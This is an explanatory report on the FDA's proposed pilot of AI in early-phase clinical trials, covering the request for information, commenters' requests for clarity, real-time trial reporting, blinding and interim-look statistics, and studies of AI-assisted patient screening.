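# The FDA's proposed pilot of AI in early-phase clinical trials and what commenters asked it to clarify

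## The proposed pilot and the comments it drew

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed the AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program. Drug developers would use artificial intelligence (AI) in the first, small studies of a new drug in people, and the FDA would assess whether it made those studies more efficient and improved the decisions that follow from them. In April 2026 the agency asked the public how to design the pilot. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026), written for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), a body for people who deal with health regulators, described the replies on 1 July. Industry and academic groups wanted the FDA to explain more clearly what the pilot is for and how it would run. They also asked for rules on who oversees it and how to measure success,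 and for an approach closer to that of regulators in other countries. The pilot does not appear to have started, as the FDA had announced no participants by early December 2026.

### Early-phase trials and the path of their data

Companies usually test a new drug in people in three phases before they apply to sell it. Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose. Investigators, the doctors who run a trial at a hospital or clinic, give the drug to a few dozen people and watch for side effects and for how the body absorbs and clears it. These people are often healthy volunteers, though in cancer research they are usually patients. The first study of a drug in people is called a first-in-human trial. In Phase 2, investigators give the drug to patients who have the disease, typically up to a few hundred, to look for early signs that it works and to narrow the dose. Phase 3 trials, the large comparisons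 that come before approval, fall outside the pilot.

The FDA did not define "early phase" when it asked for comments. In *FDA's AI in Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring took the term to mean Phase 1 and early Phase 2. The boundaries between trial phases are loose. A "Phase 1b" trial, for instance, often tests a dose in patients after an initial round of safety work.

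Early-phase trials are small enough for one patient to change the course of a study. In a traditional design for raising the dose, called "3+3", investigators start three patients on a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the investigators go higher only if none of those three has a severe side effect. They stop raising the dose once two patients at the same dose have severe side effects. A decision that affects hundreds of later patients can therefore depend on six people, which is part of what the FDA means when it calls early-phase trials a bottleneck with high uncertainty and limited patient populations.

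A trial's sponsor is responsible for it. The sponsor is usually the company that owns the drug and sometimes a university or hospital. Many sponsors pay a contract research organization (CRO) to run all or part of the work. Before anyone takes a new drug, the sponsor must submit an investigational new drug application (IND) to the FDA. For a first-in-human trial, the FDA (2026) divides the IND into a pharmacology and toxicology component (largely laboratory and animal results), a chemistry and manufacturing component, and a clinical component, which includes the trial plan. The agency then has 30 days to review it. If it raises no objection, the trial may begin. If the risks look unreasonable, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays the trial until the sponsor has dealt with the problem.

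The FDA gives that decision as its example of a go/no-go decision, a term that recurs throughout the debate about the pilot. Sponsors also make go/no-go decisions, especially when they judge whether Phase 1 results justify paying for Phase 2.

The AI pilot is easy to confuse with the Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program, a separate program that the FDA launched in September 2026. In the IND program, outside research institutions help sponsors prepare their IND applications so that they can reach the first human trial sooner. The "pilot" in the headline of RAPS's November report, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, is the IND program.

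Once a trial is running, the FDA is normally the last party to see its data. A doctor or nurse at the trial site first records what happened to a participant in the site's own files, often the hospital's electronic health record (EHR). Site staff then enter the items the trial needs into an electronic data capture (EDC) system. The sponsor or its CRO compares those entries with the original records (source data verification) and sends the site queries about gaps and contradictions. When the site has answered them, the sponsor locks the database, analyzes the data and submits the results to the FDA. The CROs' trade association, ACRO (2026), also mentions separate systems for managing the trial, storing its essential documents and handling safety information.

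Trials are slow partly because much of the work happens in batches. Renita Hite, an executive at the CRO Novotech, said in *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape* (Potter, 2026) that many sponsors still organize their work around planned data reviews, database locks and reporting milestones. Dividing trials into phases adds more delay, because each phase is typically a separate study with its own protocol, and there is usually a gap before the next one begins. In the FDA's press release about the pilot, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, complained that key data signals can take years to reach the agency.

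Makary's "years" better describes how long the full results take than how long the FDA waits to hear about an emergency. Under US rules, a sponsor has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. Janet Woodcock, who used to lead the FDA's drug center, told Potter that trials are already overseen by the investigators at the bedside, the sponsor, and independent data monitoring committees, which can look at unblinded results (showing who received which treatment) and recommend stopping the trial.

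### What the FDA asked

The FDA published its questions on 29 April 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, under the title *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). A request for information (RFI) is a call for advice and creates no binding rule. The FDA may run the pilot quite differently from what commenters recommend, or not run it at all. An agency must respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation before making it final, but it has no such duty with an RFI. Sponsors could use this RFI to suggest how the FDA should choose participants, but they could not apply through it.

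Crowell & Moring argued that companies had reason to comment because the metrics and controls the FDA settles on for the pilot could become a de facto template for what it expects elsewhere, especially once sponsors cite the pilot's outcomes in their own meetings and submissions. The firm was offering to help clients draft comments, so it had an interest in making the pilot sound important. Still, its reasoning is plausible, since companies have few other signs of what the FDA will accept from AI in a trial. Companies also had reason to be guarded, because the FDA posts electronic comments to a public docket unchanged. Anyone who wanted to keep trade secrets private had to send two paper copies, one with the confidential parts blacked out.

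The notice itself takes up three pages. In it the FDA stated four aims for the use of AI in early-phase trials:

- to improve the efficiency of trials
- to enhance safety monitoring
- to help with decisions about dose
- to allow better-informed early go/no-go decisions

The FDA also said that it would maintain its scientific and regulatory standards, and that principles aligned with a federal framework for managing AI risk would guide the pilot. It used the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This could include a statistical model that suggests the next dose or a language model that searches medical records for eligible patients.

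The pilot would be open to sponsors that are running or planning early-phase trials and that submit their applications to one of three parts of the FDA. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles most medicines, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research covers products such as vaccines and gene therapies, and the Oncology Center of Excellence works on cancer treatments across the agency. The FDA's device center is not one of the three, although Crowell & Moring pointed out that makers of wearable sensors, imaging software and other digital health products often build the tools that drug sponsors would bring to the pilot. Deputy Chief Medical Officer Mallika Mundkur would coordinate the pilot. She works in the Office of the Commissioner, which is outside the centers that review the applications.

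The FDA left most of the design open. It did not specify the number of participants, the budget or the duration. It listed eight possible uses of AI, from recruiting patients to validating endpoints (the outcomes researchers use to judge a drug), but did not rank them. The rest of the notice consists of two groups of questions, one about the pilot's design and one about how to evaluate it.

| Group | Topic | Number of questions | What the FDA wanted to know |
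|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Scope and focus | 3 | Which trial types, disease areas and AI uses to favor |
| Design | Participant selection | 2 | Criteria for sponsors, trials and technologies; how to get a representative mix |
| Design | Collaboration models | 3 | Which partnerships work best; the role of patient groups and investigators |
| Design | Operational structure | 3 | What support and infrastructure participants need, including those new to AI |
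| Design | Timeline and milestones | 3 | Length, checkpoints, and the balance of speed and rigor |
| Design | Knowledge sharing | 2 | How to spread lessons without exposing proprietary information |
| Evaluation | Trial efficiency and speed | 3 | How to measure faster starts, enrollment and moves from Phase 1 to Phase 2 |
| Evaluation | Decision quality | 3 | How to judge go/no-go decisions by the FDA and by sponsors |
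| Evaluation | Participant safety and data integrity | 3 | How to measure the detection of safety signals and the completeness of data |
| Evaluation | AI system performance | 3 | Accuracy, stability over time, and performance across populations and sites |
| Evaluation | Trustworthiness | 5 | Evidence of validity, safety, explainability, privacy and fairness |
| Evaluation | Comparative evaluation | 2 | What to compare AI-assisted trials with |
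| Evaluation | Qualitative outcomes | 3 | Trust, usability and perceived value |

The FDA asked 38 questions, 16 on design and 22 on evaluation. It asked in some detail how to measure success, and it asked more questions about trustworthiness than about any other topic. It did not ask which of its four aims should come first.

### Who replied

The FDA at first allowed 30 days for comments, until 29 May. After a request for more time, the FDA (2026) extended the deadline to 29 June and warned that it would not consider late submissions. Premier announced its comments on 29 May, and ACRO's letter followed on 24 June. Almost 240 entities commented, according to Al-Faruque.

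All of these comments therefore date from before July, even where news reports and company posts about them came later. The commenters had read the April notice, and some had heard FDA officials discuss the pilot at an industry day on 15 May. Their requests for clarity concern the plan as it stood in the spring and do not take into account what the agency did over the summer.

Two of the largest trade associations in the field replied on behalf of the companies that would be the pilot's sponsors. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represents big research-based drug companies, which have their own AI tools and trade secrets to protect. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) has a wider membership, including many small firms whose business may consist mostly of one early-phase trial.

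The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO) represents companies that trial sponsors hire. ACRO reports that its members employ nearly 470,000 people and in 2025 took part in 7,634 studies with 1.4 million patients and volunteers. Its members run AI tools in many sponsors' trials at once, so ACRO has a direct stake in who may join the pilot and on what terms.

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy is a research center at Duke University that sells no drugs or software. Its founding director, Mark McClellan, is a former FDA commissioner. FasterCures, part of the nonprofit think tank the Milken Institute, leads a coalition that wants more trials to take place in community clinics and hospitals rather than only at large academic centers. Its letter, the Milken Institute's *Request for Information on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*,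 draws on that coalition's experience with sites where staff often use more than a dozen unconnected computer systems. Premier, a company that sells purchasing, data and advisory services to health systems, supported the pilot partly as a way to widen patients' access to trials (Premier, 2026).

The pilot could directly help or hurt the products of two technology companies. Unlearn makes "digital twins", AI predictions of how each trial participant would have fared on a control treatment or standard care. Its chief scientific officer, Jonathan Walsh, wrote its comments, and the company summarized them in *Our response to the FDA's pilot on AI in early-phase trials* (2026). Paradigm Health (2026) describes itself as the sole technology provider for the FDA's real-time clinical trials, in which the agency receives agreed safety and efficacy signals while a study is still running. A larger program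 of that kind could bring it a good deal of business.

Paradigm Health also reviewed the docket for comments that sponsors submitted in their own names and found only 20, according to *The Sponsor Consensus*, Clinical Leader's summary of the company's white paper. That is about one-twelfth of the RAPS total. The count comes from a vendor and leaves out the many sponsors that relied on PhRMA or BIO to comment for them, but it means that most of the comments came from organizations that would not be responsible for a trial in the pilot.

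## Setting the objective: AI tools or real-time data

The FDA announced the pilot twice in two days and gave it two different purposes. In a press release on 28 April 2026, the FDA called it a pilot for real-time clinical trials (RTCTs), which report signals to the agency while they are under way. In the Federal Register notice the next day, the FDA focused on AI throughout and never mentioned real-time trials. In the press release, the agency treated AI as a means of running real-time trials, writing that advances in AI and data science give sponsors and trial sites the opportunity to do so.

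The ambiguity remained on 15 May, when FDA officials took questions in a two-hour online session that commenters call the Industry Day. The event's title included "Real-Time Clinical Trials RFI", but the description below it presented the pilot as a way to assess AI (FDA, 2026). The event page has no recording or transcript, so the best record of the discussion is in the comments that followed. According to Al-Faruque, Duke-Margolis wrote that officials had suggested sponsors could adapt projects already under way. ACRO (2026) thanked the agency for recognizing existing standards for AI and for trials. The session does not seem to have settled the pilot's purpose, because Duke-Margolis still asked for the FDA's highest-priority goals in the same comments.

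The almost 240 comments therefore do not all address the same proposal. Paradigm Health framed its comments as a response to the FDA's real-time clinical trials (RTCT) initiative, and Milken Institute (2026) commended the agency for starting the program, while PhRMA wrote mainly about AI tools. Schell reported in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (2026) on 5 June that the idea's two most visible champions at the FDA, Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh, had both left and could no longer clarify the objective. No new champion had emerged by then.

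Real-time reporting and AI overlap, but a trial can use either without the other. A sponsor could send the FDA a weekly count of severe side effects using only a spreadsheet. It could also use an AI model to choose the next dose but report the results only at the end of the trial, as sponsors do now. A trial uses both when software has to read doctors' notes and scan reports to find the events the FDA wants reported, which is roughly what happens in the two trials the agency chose as its proofs of concept.

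### How a real-time trial works

AstraZeneca's trial, TRAVERSE, is a Phase 2 study of a three-drug combination for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, in people who have not yet had treatment for it. The sites include MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's trial, STREAM-SCLC, is a Phase 1b study of the drug tarlatamab in small cell lung cancer that has not spread widely. Both companies use Study Conduct, a platform that Paradigm Health adapted for the purpose. From the FDA's announcement and the company's own description in Paradigm Health (2026), the process runs as follows:

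1. The FDA meets the sponsor, and they agree on the criteria for reporting a signal.
2. Doctors and nurses record the participant's care in the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), as they would anyway.
3. Paradigm's software takes data directly from the EHR and other sources, including free text.
4. The software checks those data against the data points and reporting criteria that the FDA has defined.
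5. When the data meet a criterion, the software sends the signal to both the sponsor and the FDA, and leaves the rest of the record behind.

*FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Makary's examples of what might trigger a signal: a participant's fever, a hospital admission, or a scan showing a smaller tumor. "Real time" is a loose term here. Makary spoke of regulators watching events in the cloud as they happened, but Paradigm's chief executive, Kent Thoelke, promised signals in days rather than months.

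By 28 April the FDA had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm, and it concluded that the technical framework was feasible. That conclusion is fair but narrow. The FDA's announcement did not say how many signals it had received, what they were about, or how it had validated them. The agency reported no signals from Amgen's trial, which was still choosing its final sites. Yet Paradigm described both trials as operational that same day, and in August Thoelke dated the start of real-time work with both companies to December, according to *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access* (Caffrey, 2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile unless Paradigm and Thoelke were counting a good deal of preparation.

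TRAVERSE is also an easy test. Its registry entry, *A Multicentre, Phase II, Randomised, Open-label Study*, gives a start date of 13 December 2023, so AstraZeneca added real-time reporting to a trial that was already more than two years old. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax and Rituximab* lists the trial as no longer recruiting. If so, it cannot show whether real-time methods speed up enrollment. Because the trial is open-label, doctors and participants know which drugs each person is taking, so it offers no evidence on whether signals can be sent to the FDA without revealing treatments that are meant to stay secret.

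Its main result will not come soon either. The trial will measure how many participants have no detectable cancer, even on a very sensitive test, after 13 cycles of treatment, and AstraZeneca expects to finish collecting that data in January 2029. Faster reporting can let the FDA see results sooner once they exist, but it cannot shorten the treatment itself.

The FDA will at first also keep collecting the trial data in the traditional way, according to Healio's *Real-time clinical trials may 'fundamentally transform' research landscape* (2026). It could later compare the early signals with the final, checked data and count how many signals were wrong and how many the software missed, which may be a more useful finding. Even so, good results from two large companies and leading cancer centers would not show that a small company could do the same. The Milken Institute warned that RTCTs might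 remain something only the best-resourced sponsors can run.

The companies have their own reasons for taking part. Paul Burton, Amgen's chief medical officer, told Schell that the company mainly wanted to learn whether a trial built into routine care could work credibly and reduce the burden on patients and sites. That differs from both aims the FDA announced.

### What commenters asked the FDA to settle

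BIO asked the FDA whether its primary objective was to advance real-time trials or to promote AI tools more broadly. BIO leaned toward real-time trials, describing AI as one possible route to real-time data sharing and asking the agency to consider others. It argued that AI in clinical trials was a much bigger subject and deserved separate discussions with industry, patient groups and academic researchers. It also suggested a public workshop to compare approaches to AI and data sharing.

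PhRMA also wanted to separate AI from RTCTs, but unlike the other association, it treated the pilot as a test of AI. It asked the FDA to clarify how RTCTs might fit in and to engage on them separately.

Delay is a weaker objection to a workshop now than it was in the spring, when the FDA intended to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. On 3 November, Schell, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, still described the wider pilot only as a request for information.

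Duke-Margolis asked what regulatory gap the FDA was trying to close and cautioned that not every decision benefits from speed. At least three gaps are possible, and each would lead to a different pilot.

Sponsors already have to report the gravest unexpected reactions within days, so the dangers the FDA may learn about too late are mostly patterns across participants. For instance, several participants might have mildly abnormal liver tests, none serious enough to report alone. Real-time signals could help the FDA notice such a pattern sooner, if someone has defined it as a signal.

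The pause between trial phases may be too long. In its press release, the FDA stressed this gap and said that real-time trials could minimize or eliminate it. But the FDA's late access to the data is only one cause of the pause. ACRO lists other activities that often delay the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, including finishing the next protocol, activating sites and preparing to recruit patients. Sending signals to FDA reviewers in real time would not speed up any of these.

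The gap may instead be that sponsors don't know what evidence the FDA will accept from an AI model. Faster data reporting wouldn't fix that, so in that case the pilot should focus on AI, and real-time reporting would be a distraction.

### What "real-time data" could mean

BIO also asked what the FDA meant by real-time data access and review, and named three possibilities that differ in speed and in how much the data have been checked.

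| Kind of data | When the FDA could see them | Who has checked them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw health records | Within hours or days | The clinician who wrote the entry | Clinicians write them for patient care, and the cause of an event may still be unclear |
| Uncleaned data in the electronic data capture (EDC) system | After site staff enter them | Site staff | Entry errors, gaps and unanswered queries |
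| Datasets that the sponsor releases after verification | After staff resolve the queries | The site and the sponsor or its contract research organization | They arrive late, which removes much of the point of real-time review |

Suppose a participant goes to hospital on a Saturday with a high fever. The doctor on duty writes in the EHR that the trial drug may be responsible. On Tuesday a research coordinator enters the fever in the EDC system as "possibly drug-related". Two weeks later the sponsor's monitor asks about the entry, and the investigator replies that a blood test found an ordinary infection. The verified dataset then shows an infection unrelated to the drug.

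If the agreed signal is "a participant went into hospital", all three sources give the same answer, so the FDA might as well have it on Saturday. If the signal is "a fever that the drug may have caused", the two earlier sources give a false alarm. Raw data can often be enough for facts such as hospital admissions and laboratory values, but judgments about cause usually require the data to be checked first. The FDA could reasonably answer BIO's question separately for each signal, instead of choosing one kind of data for the whole pilot.

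BIO asked the FDA to keep to its earlier statement that it did not expect to require patient-level data and would use predefined signals instead. This would protect participants' privacy and sponsors' confidential information, but it would not resolve the question about sources, because software can compute a signal from any of the three sources. An anonymous signal may still be based on an unreliable doctor's note.

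It is also unclear how much a signal differs from patient-level data. Makary's examples concern one patient's fever or one patient's tumor. A biotech executive whose praise appeared in a press release from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, understood signals to be aggregates, such as the percentage of tumors that respond. Individual and aggregate results are very different in a large trial, but in a group of three patients at one dose, "one of three had a severe reaction" is close to a fact about an individual, and staff at the site would know whom it described. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reported that the FDA would not collect *all* patient-level data, so it could still collect some.

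#### Health records or trial databases

ACRO asked the FDA to say "EDC system" instead of "EHR", because the agency sometimes seemed to use "EHR" and "EDC" interchangeably. An EHR may contain decades of medical history unrelated to the trial. ACRO pointed out that companies cannot directly open patients' EHRs without explicit authorization, and that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds the FDA's industry partners even though the agency itself is exempt. It argued that the choice of term affects what consent forms must cover, how organizations govern the data, and what inspectors may look at.

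ACRO is right about the distinction, but its proposed wording would not fit the trials that the FDA has already started. Paradigm's software does read the EHR. In a quotation collected by HHS, Thoelke said the FDA was asking the company to identify signals in the EHR. Emma Meagher, who oversees clinical research at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, told Schell that staff can transmit data as soon as they enter them in the source documents. Much of the promised time saving comes from skipping the transfer into a separate trial database. HIPAA does not rule this out, because participants can authorize access to their records, but the consent form has to describe that access plainly.

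The disagreement is partly commercial. ACRO's members run trials through EDC and related systems, while Paradigm sells a way to avoid entering the same data twice. A pilot limited to EDC data would favor the existing method, and one that required EHR access would favor hospitals with suitable software and the vendor that already works with the FDA. The agency could avoid favoring either side by specifying the signal and its required accuracy and letting sponsors choose the data source.

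ACRO also uses "signal" differently from the FDA, which has mostly talked about what is happening to patients. ACRO's examples include slow enrollment, overdue staff training and late safety reviews, which show how well people are running a trial. ACRO wants software to find these problems inside the systems where the work happens and to send only alerts and summaries to a central point. Both kinds of signal could be useful, but the FDA would learn little about a drug from a pilot that collected only ACRO's kind.

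#### Collecting less

Collecting data faster still leaves open how much to collect. Jennifer Litton, the chief clinical research officer at MD Anderson, told Healio that researchers gather many data points that nobody looks at. If a sponsor automates its present data collection without changing it, those unused data points will arrive sooner and in larger numbers. Walsh said the FDA was overloaded with data and asked whether it could make decisions from signals alone, which suggests he had something more ambitious in mind.

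Giving reviewers only the signals would be a bigger change than either AI or faster reporting. They could then find only the problems that someone had anticipated, and early-phase trials exist partly to find unexpected ones. The FDA's plan to keep collecting full data in parallel therefore matters. Reviewers could try making a decision from the signals first, then check whether the complete data would have changed it.

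### The case for early review and the risks

Makary began his argument for RTCTs by saying that about 45% of the time between the start of Phase 1 and the application for approval was "dead time", spent on paperwork with no active research. Walsh said the plan could take "months, if not years" off drug development. Litton said patients could benefit because researchers might see earlier that a treatment was working, that it was failing and they should move on, or that it was causing harm they could learn to manage.

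These are good reasons to try it, though the 45% is an upper limit that real-time reporting alone could not come near, because some of that time goes to raising money, writing protocols and opening sites. Janet Woodcock, the former head of the FDA's drug center, told Potter that other changes, particularly "seamless" trials that move from one phase to the next without stopping, could shorten development more. She expected RTCTs to be a very modest tool for special circumstances. She said many thousands of trials are under way, and the FDA has only some hundreds of reviewers. That works out to ten or more trials for each reviewer to watch, on top of their existing work.

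Woodcock's objection is stronger against Makary's eventual goal of real-time trials in every phase than against a small pilot. She conceded that real-time review might suit a few high-risk studies, and some first-in-human trials would surely qualify.

#### Immature signals

Early results from a few patients are unreliable even when every record is correct. If a drug shrinks tumors in 30% of patients, there is about a 16% chance that it will do so in at least three of the first five, for an observed response rate of 60% or more. After 30 patients, the chance of an observed rate that high is less than one in a thousand.

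Errors in the records add to the problem. Mark Tobolowsky and James Valentine, lawyers who help companies deal with the FDA, wrote in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026) that they had often seen raw data that did not give the most accurate picture, because of collection errors or because something else had affected the outcome. They argued that cleaning and analyzing the data takes time for good reason. They also defended formal meetings with the FDA, after Walsh suggested that real-time data might eventually make some of them unnecessary. Clients pay them to help with such meetings, so they are not neutral. But PhRMA had a similar concern and asked the agency to confirm that joining the pilot would not delay or replace a sponsor's standard meetings.

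#### Unblinding

In a blinded trial, participants, doctors and usually the sponsor do not know who is receiving the drug and who the comparison treatment. This stops their expectations from affecting how they report symptoms or judge results. Tobolowsky and Valentine asked how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor that is supposed to remain blinded.

Paradigm's current design does not solve this, because it sends signals to both the sponsor and the FDA. If the signals show which treatment each patient had, the sponsor is no longer blinded. If they combine the two groups, the FDA may learn very little from them. Four severe reactions among 20 participants could mean two in each group, which would be no cause for suspicion, or four on the drug and none on the comparison, which would be alarming. A third arrangement would give the unblinded signals to the FDA alone. The agency would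 then know more about the drug than the sponsor did, and a sudden call from a reviewer would give the sponsor a strong hint about the unblinded results.

Independent data monitoring committees already avoid this problem, because they can recommend stopping a trial without telling the sponsor the details. The FDA could receive alerts from such a committee, or it could limit the first pilot to open-label trials and address the problem later. Many early cancer trials are open-label, so the second option would leave plenty of trials to choose from, but the results would not apply to blinded trials.

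#### Who is in charge

Tobolowsky and Valentine worried that RTCTs would give the FDA a role close to a monitoring committee's, and asked what would happen if the FDA and the committee disagreed. They also asked what would happen to the sponsor's obligations if sites or contractors sent data directly to the agency and the agency knew more than the sponsor.

The sponsor and the FDA might each wait for the other to act on a worrying signal. The sponsor, knowing that the FDA has seen it too, might take the agency's silence as reassurance, while the FDA reviewer might assume that the sponsor is looking into it. ACRO's answer is to keep the sponsor as the "Clinical Fiduciary", the party that interprets safety signals and provides medical oversight. ACRO also proposed that the pilot test ways for third parties to validate signals when the FDA may make a decision before a study ends.

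Both proposals work only if people agree on the details in advance. Renita Hite of Novotech told Potter that before a study begins, sponsors need to decide which signals to share, how to define them, who reviews them, and how large a change requires escalation. Alicia Baker of Fortrea, another contract research organization, suggested rehearsing with realistic scenarios before the FDA is looking at the same data. The pilot's participants could do this with little extra technology. They would also have to state in writing that silence from the FDA does not mean approval.

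### How repeated looks produce false results

Tobolowsky and Valentine also objected on statistical grounds that repeatedly checking data as they come in makes a wrong conclusion more likely.

Suppose a trial compares a drug that has no effect with a placebo in 100 people. Researchers commonly use a 5% significance test, so if they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Now suppose they test after every 20 participants and stop the first time the result passes the same 5% threshold. Here is what would happen, on average, in 1,000 such trials.

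| Participants so far | Trials that stop with a false result at this look | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 33 | 83 |
| 60 | 24 | 107 |
| 80 | 19 | 126 |
| 100 | 16 | 142 |

The false-positive rate has risen from 5% to about 14%. The useless drug would look helpful in about half of these false positives and harmful in the other half. The rate would be about 23% if the five tests used separate groups of people, but it is lower here because each look includes all the earlier participants, so the results tend to be similar. With 20 looks the rate reaches about 25%, and a live feed allows far more than 20.

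Looking at interim results raises the false-positive rate only if someone may act on them. Statisticians have known for decades how to correct for this, provided that researchers fix the number of looks and the thresholds before the trial starts. Pocock's method uses a stricter threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five looks, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes it extremely hard to stop early and leaves the last threshold at about 4.1%, close to the usual 5%. With either method, a drug that works has to show a clearer effect to pass an early test, and the trial may need somewhat more participants.

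Many early-phase trials have no placebo group and do not depend on a 5% test, but repeated checks cause the same problem with any threshold. If a sponsor will move to Phase 2 as soon as the observed response rate passes 40%, a drug with a true rate of 30% has more chances to pass when the sponsor checks every week.

The FDA and the sponsors agreed on reporting criteria for both proof-of-concept trials. This is the right kind of protection, but the criteria cover when to send a signal, without setting rules for acting on it. Tobolowsky and Valentine noted that FDA reviewers often run their own unplanned analyses once a trial is complete, and asked what would stop them from doing so while it was still running. The pilot would need a written answer. In TRAVERSE, the parties set the criteria about two years into an open-label trial, so some of them may already have known how it was going.

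Safety monitoring needs a different balance, because a strict threshold that prevents false alarms also delays true ones, and participants may be harmed in the meantime. Early-phase trials often handle this with simple stopping rules, such as the one in the "3+3" design. It makes sense to set a low threshold for sending safety signals to a person for prompt review, and to reserve strict thresholds for claims that a drug works.

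### What each objective would mean for the pilot

The FDA could prioritize AI tools, prioritize real-time data, or run a separate track for each. The choice would affect who could join the pilot and what they would have to do.

| | AI tools first | Real-time data first |
|---|---|---|
| What a sponsor would bring | An AI tool and a task or decision it should improve | A trial, a set of signals and a way to send them |
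| Whether AI is necessary | Yes | Only if software has to interpret the records |
| Whether a live link to the FDA is necessary | No | Yes |
| What the FDA must settle first | How to judge a tool for its particular role | The source of the data, blinding, and who may act on a signal |
| Extra work for FDA reviewers | Mostly when they assess the tool and its results | Throughout the trial |
| What success would teach | Whether the tool improved the trial or the decision | Whether early signals were accurate and helped anyone act sooner |

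If the pilot prioritized AI tools, a small company could test a dose-selection model without building a connection to the FDA. A sponsor with a well-run database but no AI could take part if the pilot prioritized real-time data instead, and BIO seemed to want this when it asked about alternative approaches. A real-time data pilot would probably start with open-label trials at hospitals that already have the right systems.

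The FDA would learn least from combining AI tools and real-time data in each trial. If a trial used AI to find patients, sent live signals to the FDA and then finished four months early, nobody could tell which of the two had saved the time. Separate tracks would avoid that problem, and some sponsors could still join both with different trials. The drawback is that the FDA would have to staff two small programs instead of one, and Woodcock's point about reviewers' time applies to each.

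If the FDA can pursue only one objective, its notice is better suited to AI tools, because none of the 38 questions covers where real-time data should come from, how to keep a trial blinded, or who may act on a signal. Some commenters addressed these issues anyway. But if the FDA makes real-time trials the main objective, it should ask the public about them directly before it chooses participants.

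## Choosing which uses of AI to test

If the FDA puts AI tools first, it still has to decide which ones to test. The eight uses in its notice differ greatly in how serious a mistake would be and in how much researchers already know about them. Most involve finding eligible patients, monitoring safety, choosing doses, or supporting go/no-go decisions. Endpoint validation is the least suited to a small pilot because researchers have to show, usually across many trials, that an early measurement predicts how patients fare later.

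| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and eligibility screening | Health records and the trial's entry criteria | A list of patients who seem to qualify | Site staff, who check the list and approach patients | An eligible patient never hears of the trial, or an unsuitable one faces a risk the criteria should have prevented |
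| Safety monitoring | Side-effect reports, laboratory results, vital signs, sometimes data from wearable sensors | An alert, or a ranked list of cases to review | The investigator and the sponsor's medical staff | More participants receive a harmful dose, or false alarms use up reviewers' time |
| Dose selection | Doses given and reactions so far, sometimes drug levels in the blood | A suggested next dose and an estimate of its risk | The sponsor and the investigators | Too high a dose injures people; too low a dose can make a good drug look useless |
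| Go/no-go support | Results so far and data from earlier trials | An estimate of whether the drug works, or of the next trial's chances | The sponsor's managers, or FDA reviewers | Patients join trials of a useless drug, or a company drops a good one |

### Recruitment and eligibility screening

Recruitment is the use of AI with the most evidence behind it. The review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) ranks it as the most mature use in practice. Two recent randomized studies both found that AI can identify more eligible patients, but they did not both find that it saves time.

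Ozan Unlu and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff or by RECTIFIER, a language-model tool that compares clinical notes with a trial's criteria. In the AI group, staff briefly reviewed only the charts that the tool had passed. Screening found 458 eligible patients in the AI group and 284 in the manual group over the same period, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* (2025). Callers who did not know which method had found each patient then invited the eligible patients to join the trial. Thirty-five people from the AI group enrolled, compared with 19 from the manual group.

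Unlu concluded that AI could almost halve the time it takes to fill a trial, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 54 enrollments. If the two groups were the same size, the true ratio of their enrollment rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.05 to 3.2. Three of the researchers, including Unlu, disclosed equity in a company called AIwithCare.

In the second study, *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening*, Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues (2026) had research staff check the past charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with a language model's help. The model's help raised accuracy from 71.1% to 76.5% but did not save time. Staff took 37.4 minutes per chart with the model and 37.8 without it.

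Parikh suggested in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff had spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work. AI help raised accuracy on biomarkers, such as the mutations in a tumor, from 81% to 91%, but it made staff less accurate on performance status, a score of how well a patient copes with daily life. Staff tended to follow the model when it was badly wrong (automation bias). In some areas where it was right, they were too skeptical and did worse than the model alone.

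Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the model alone was less accurate overall than the staff. In the same article, Parikh estimated that a busy cancer center could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. This is hard to reconcile with unchanged review times, unless the estimate refers to patients whom staff would otherwise have wrongly ruled out. The software company Mendel.ai funded the study, though Winship says the company had no part in the design or analysis. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* (2026) cites an earlier comparison across three cancer trials, in which Mendel.ai's software raised the number of correctly identified patients by 24–50%. The measures differ, but a gain of five percentage points in a randomized study looks much more modest.

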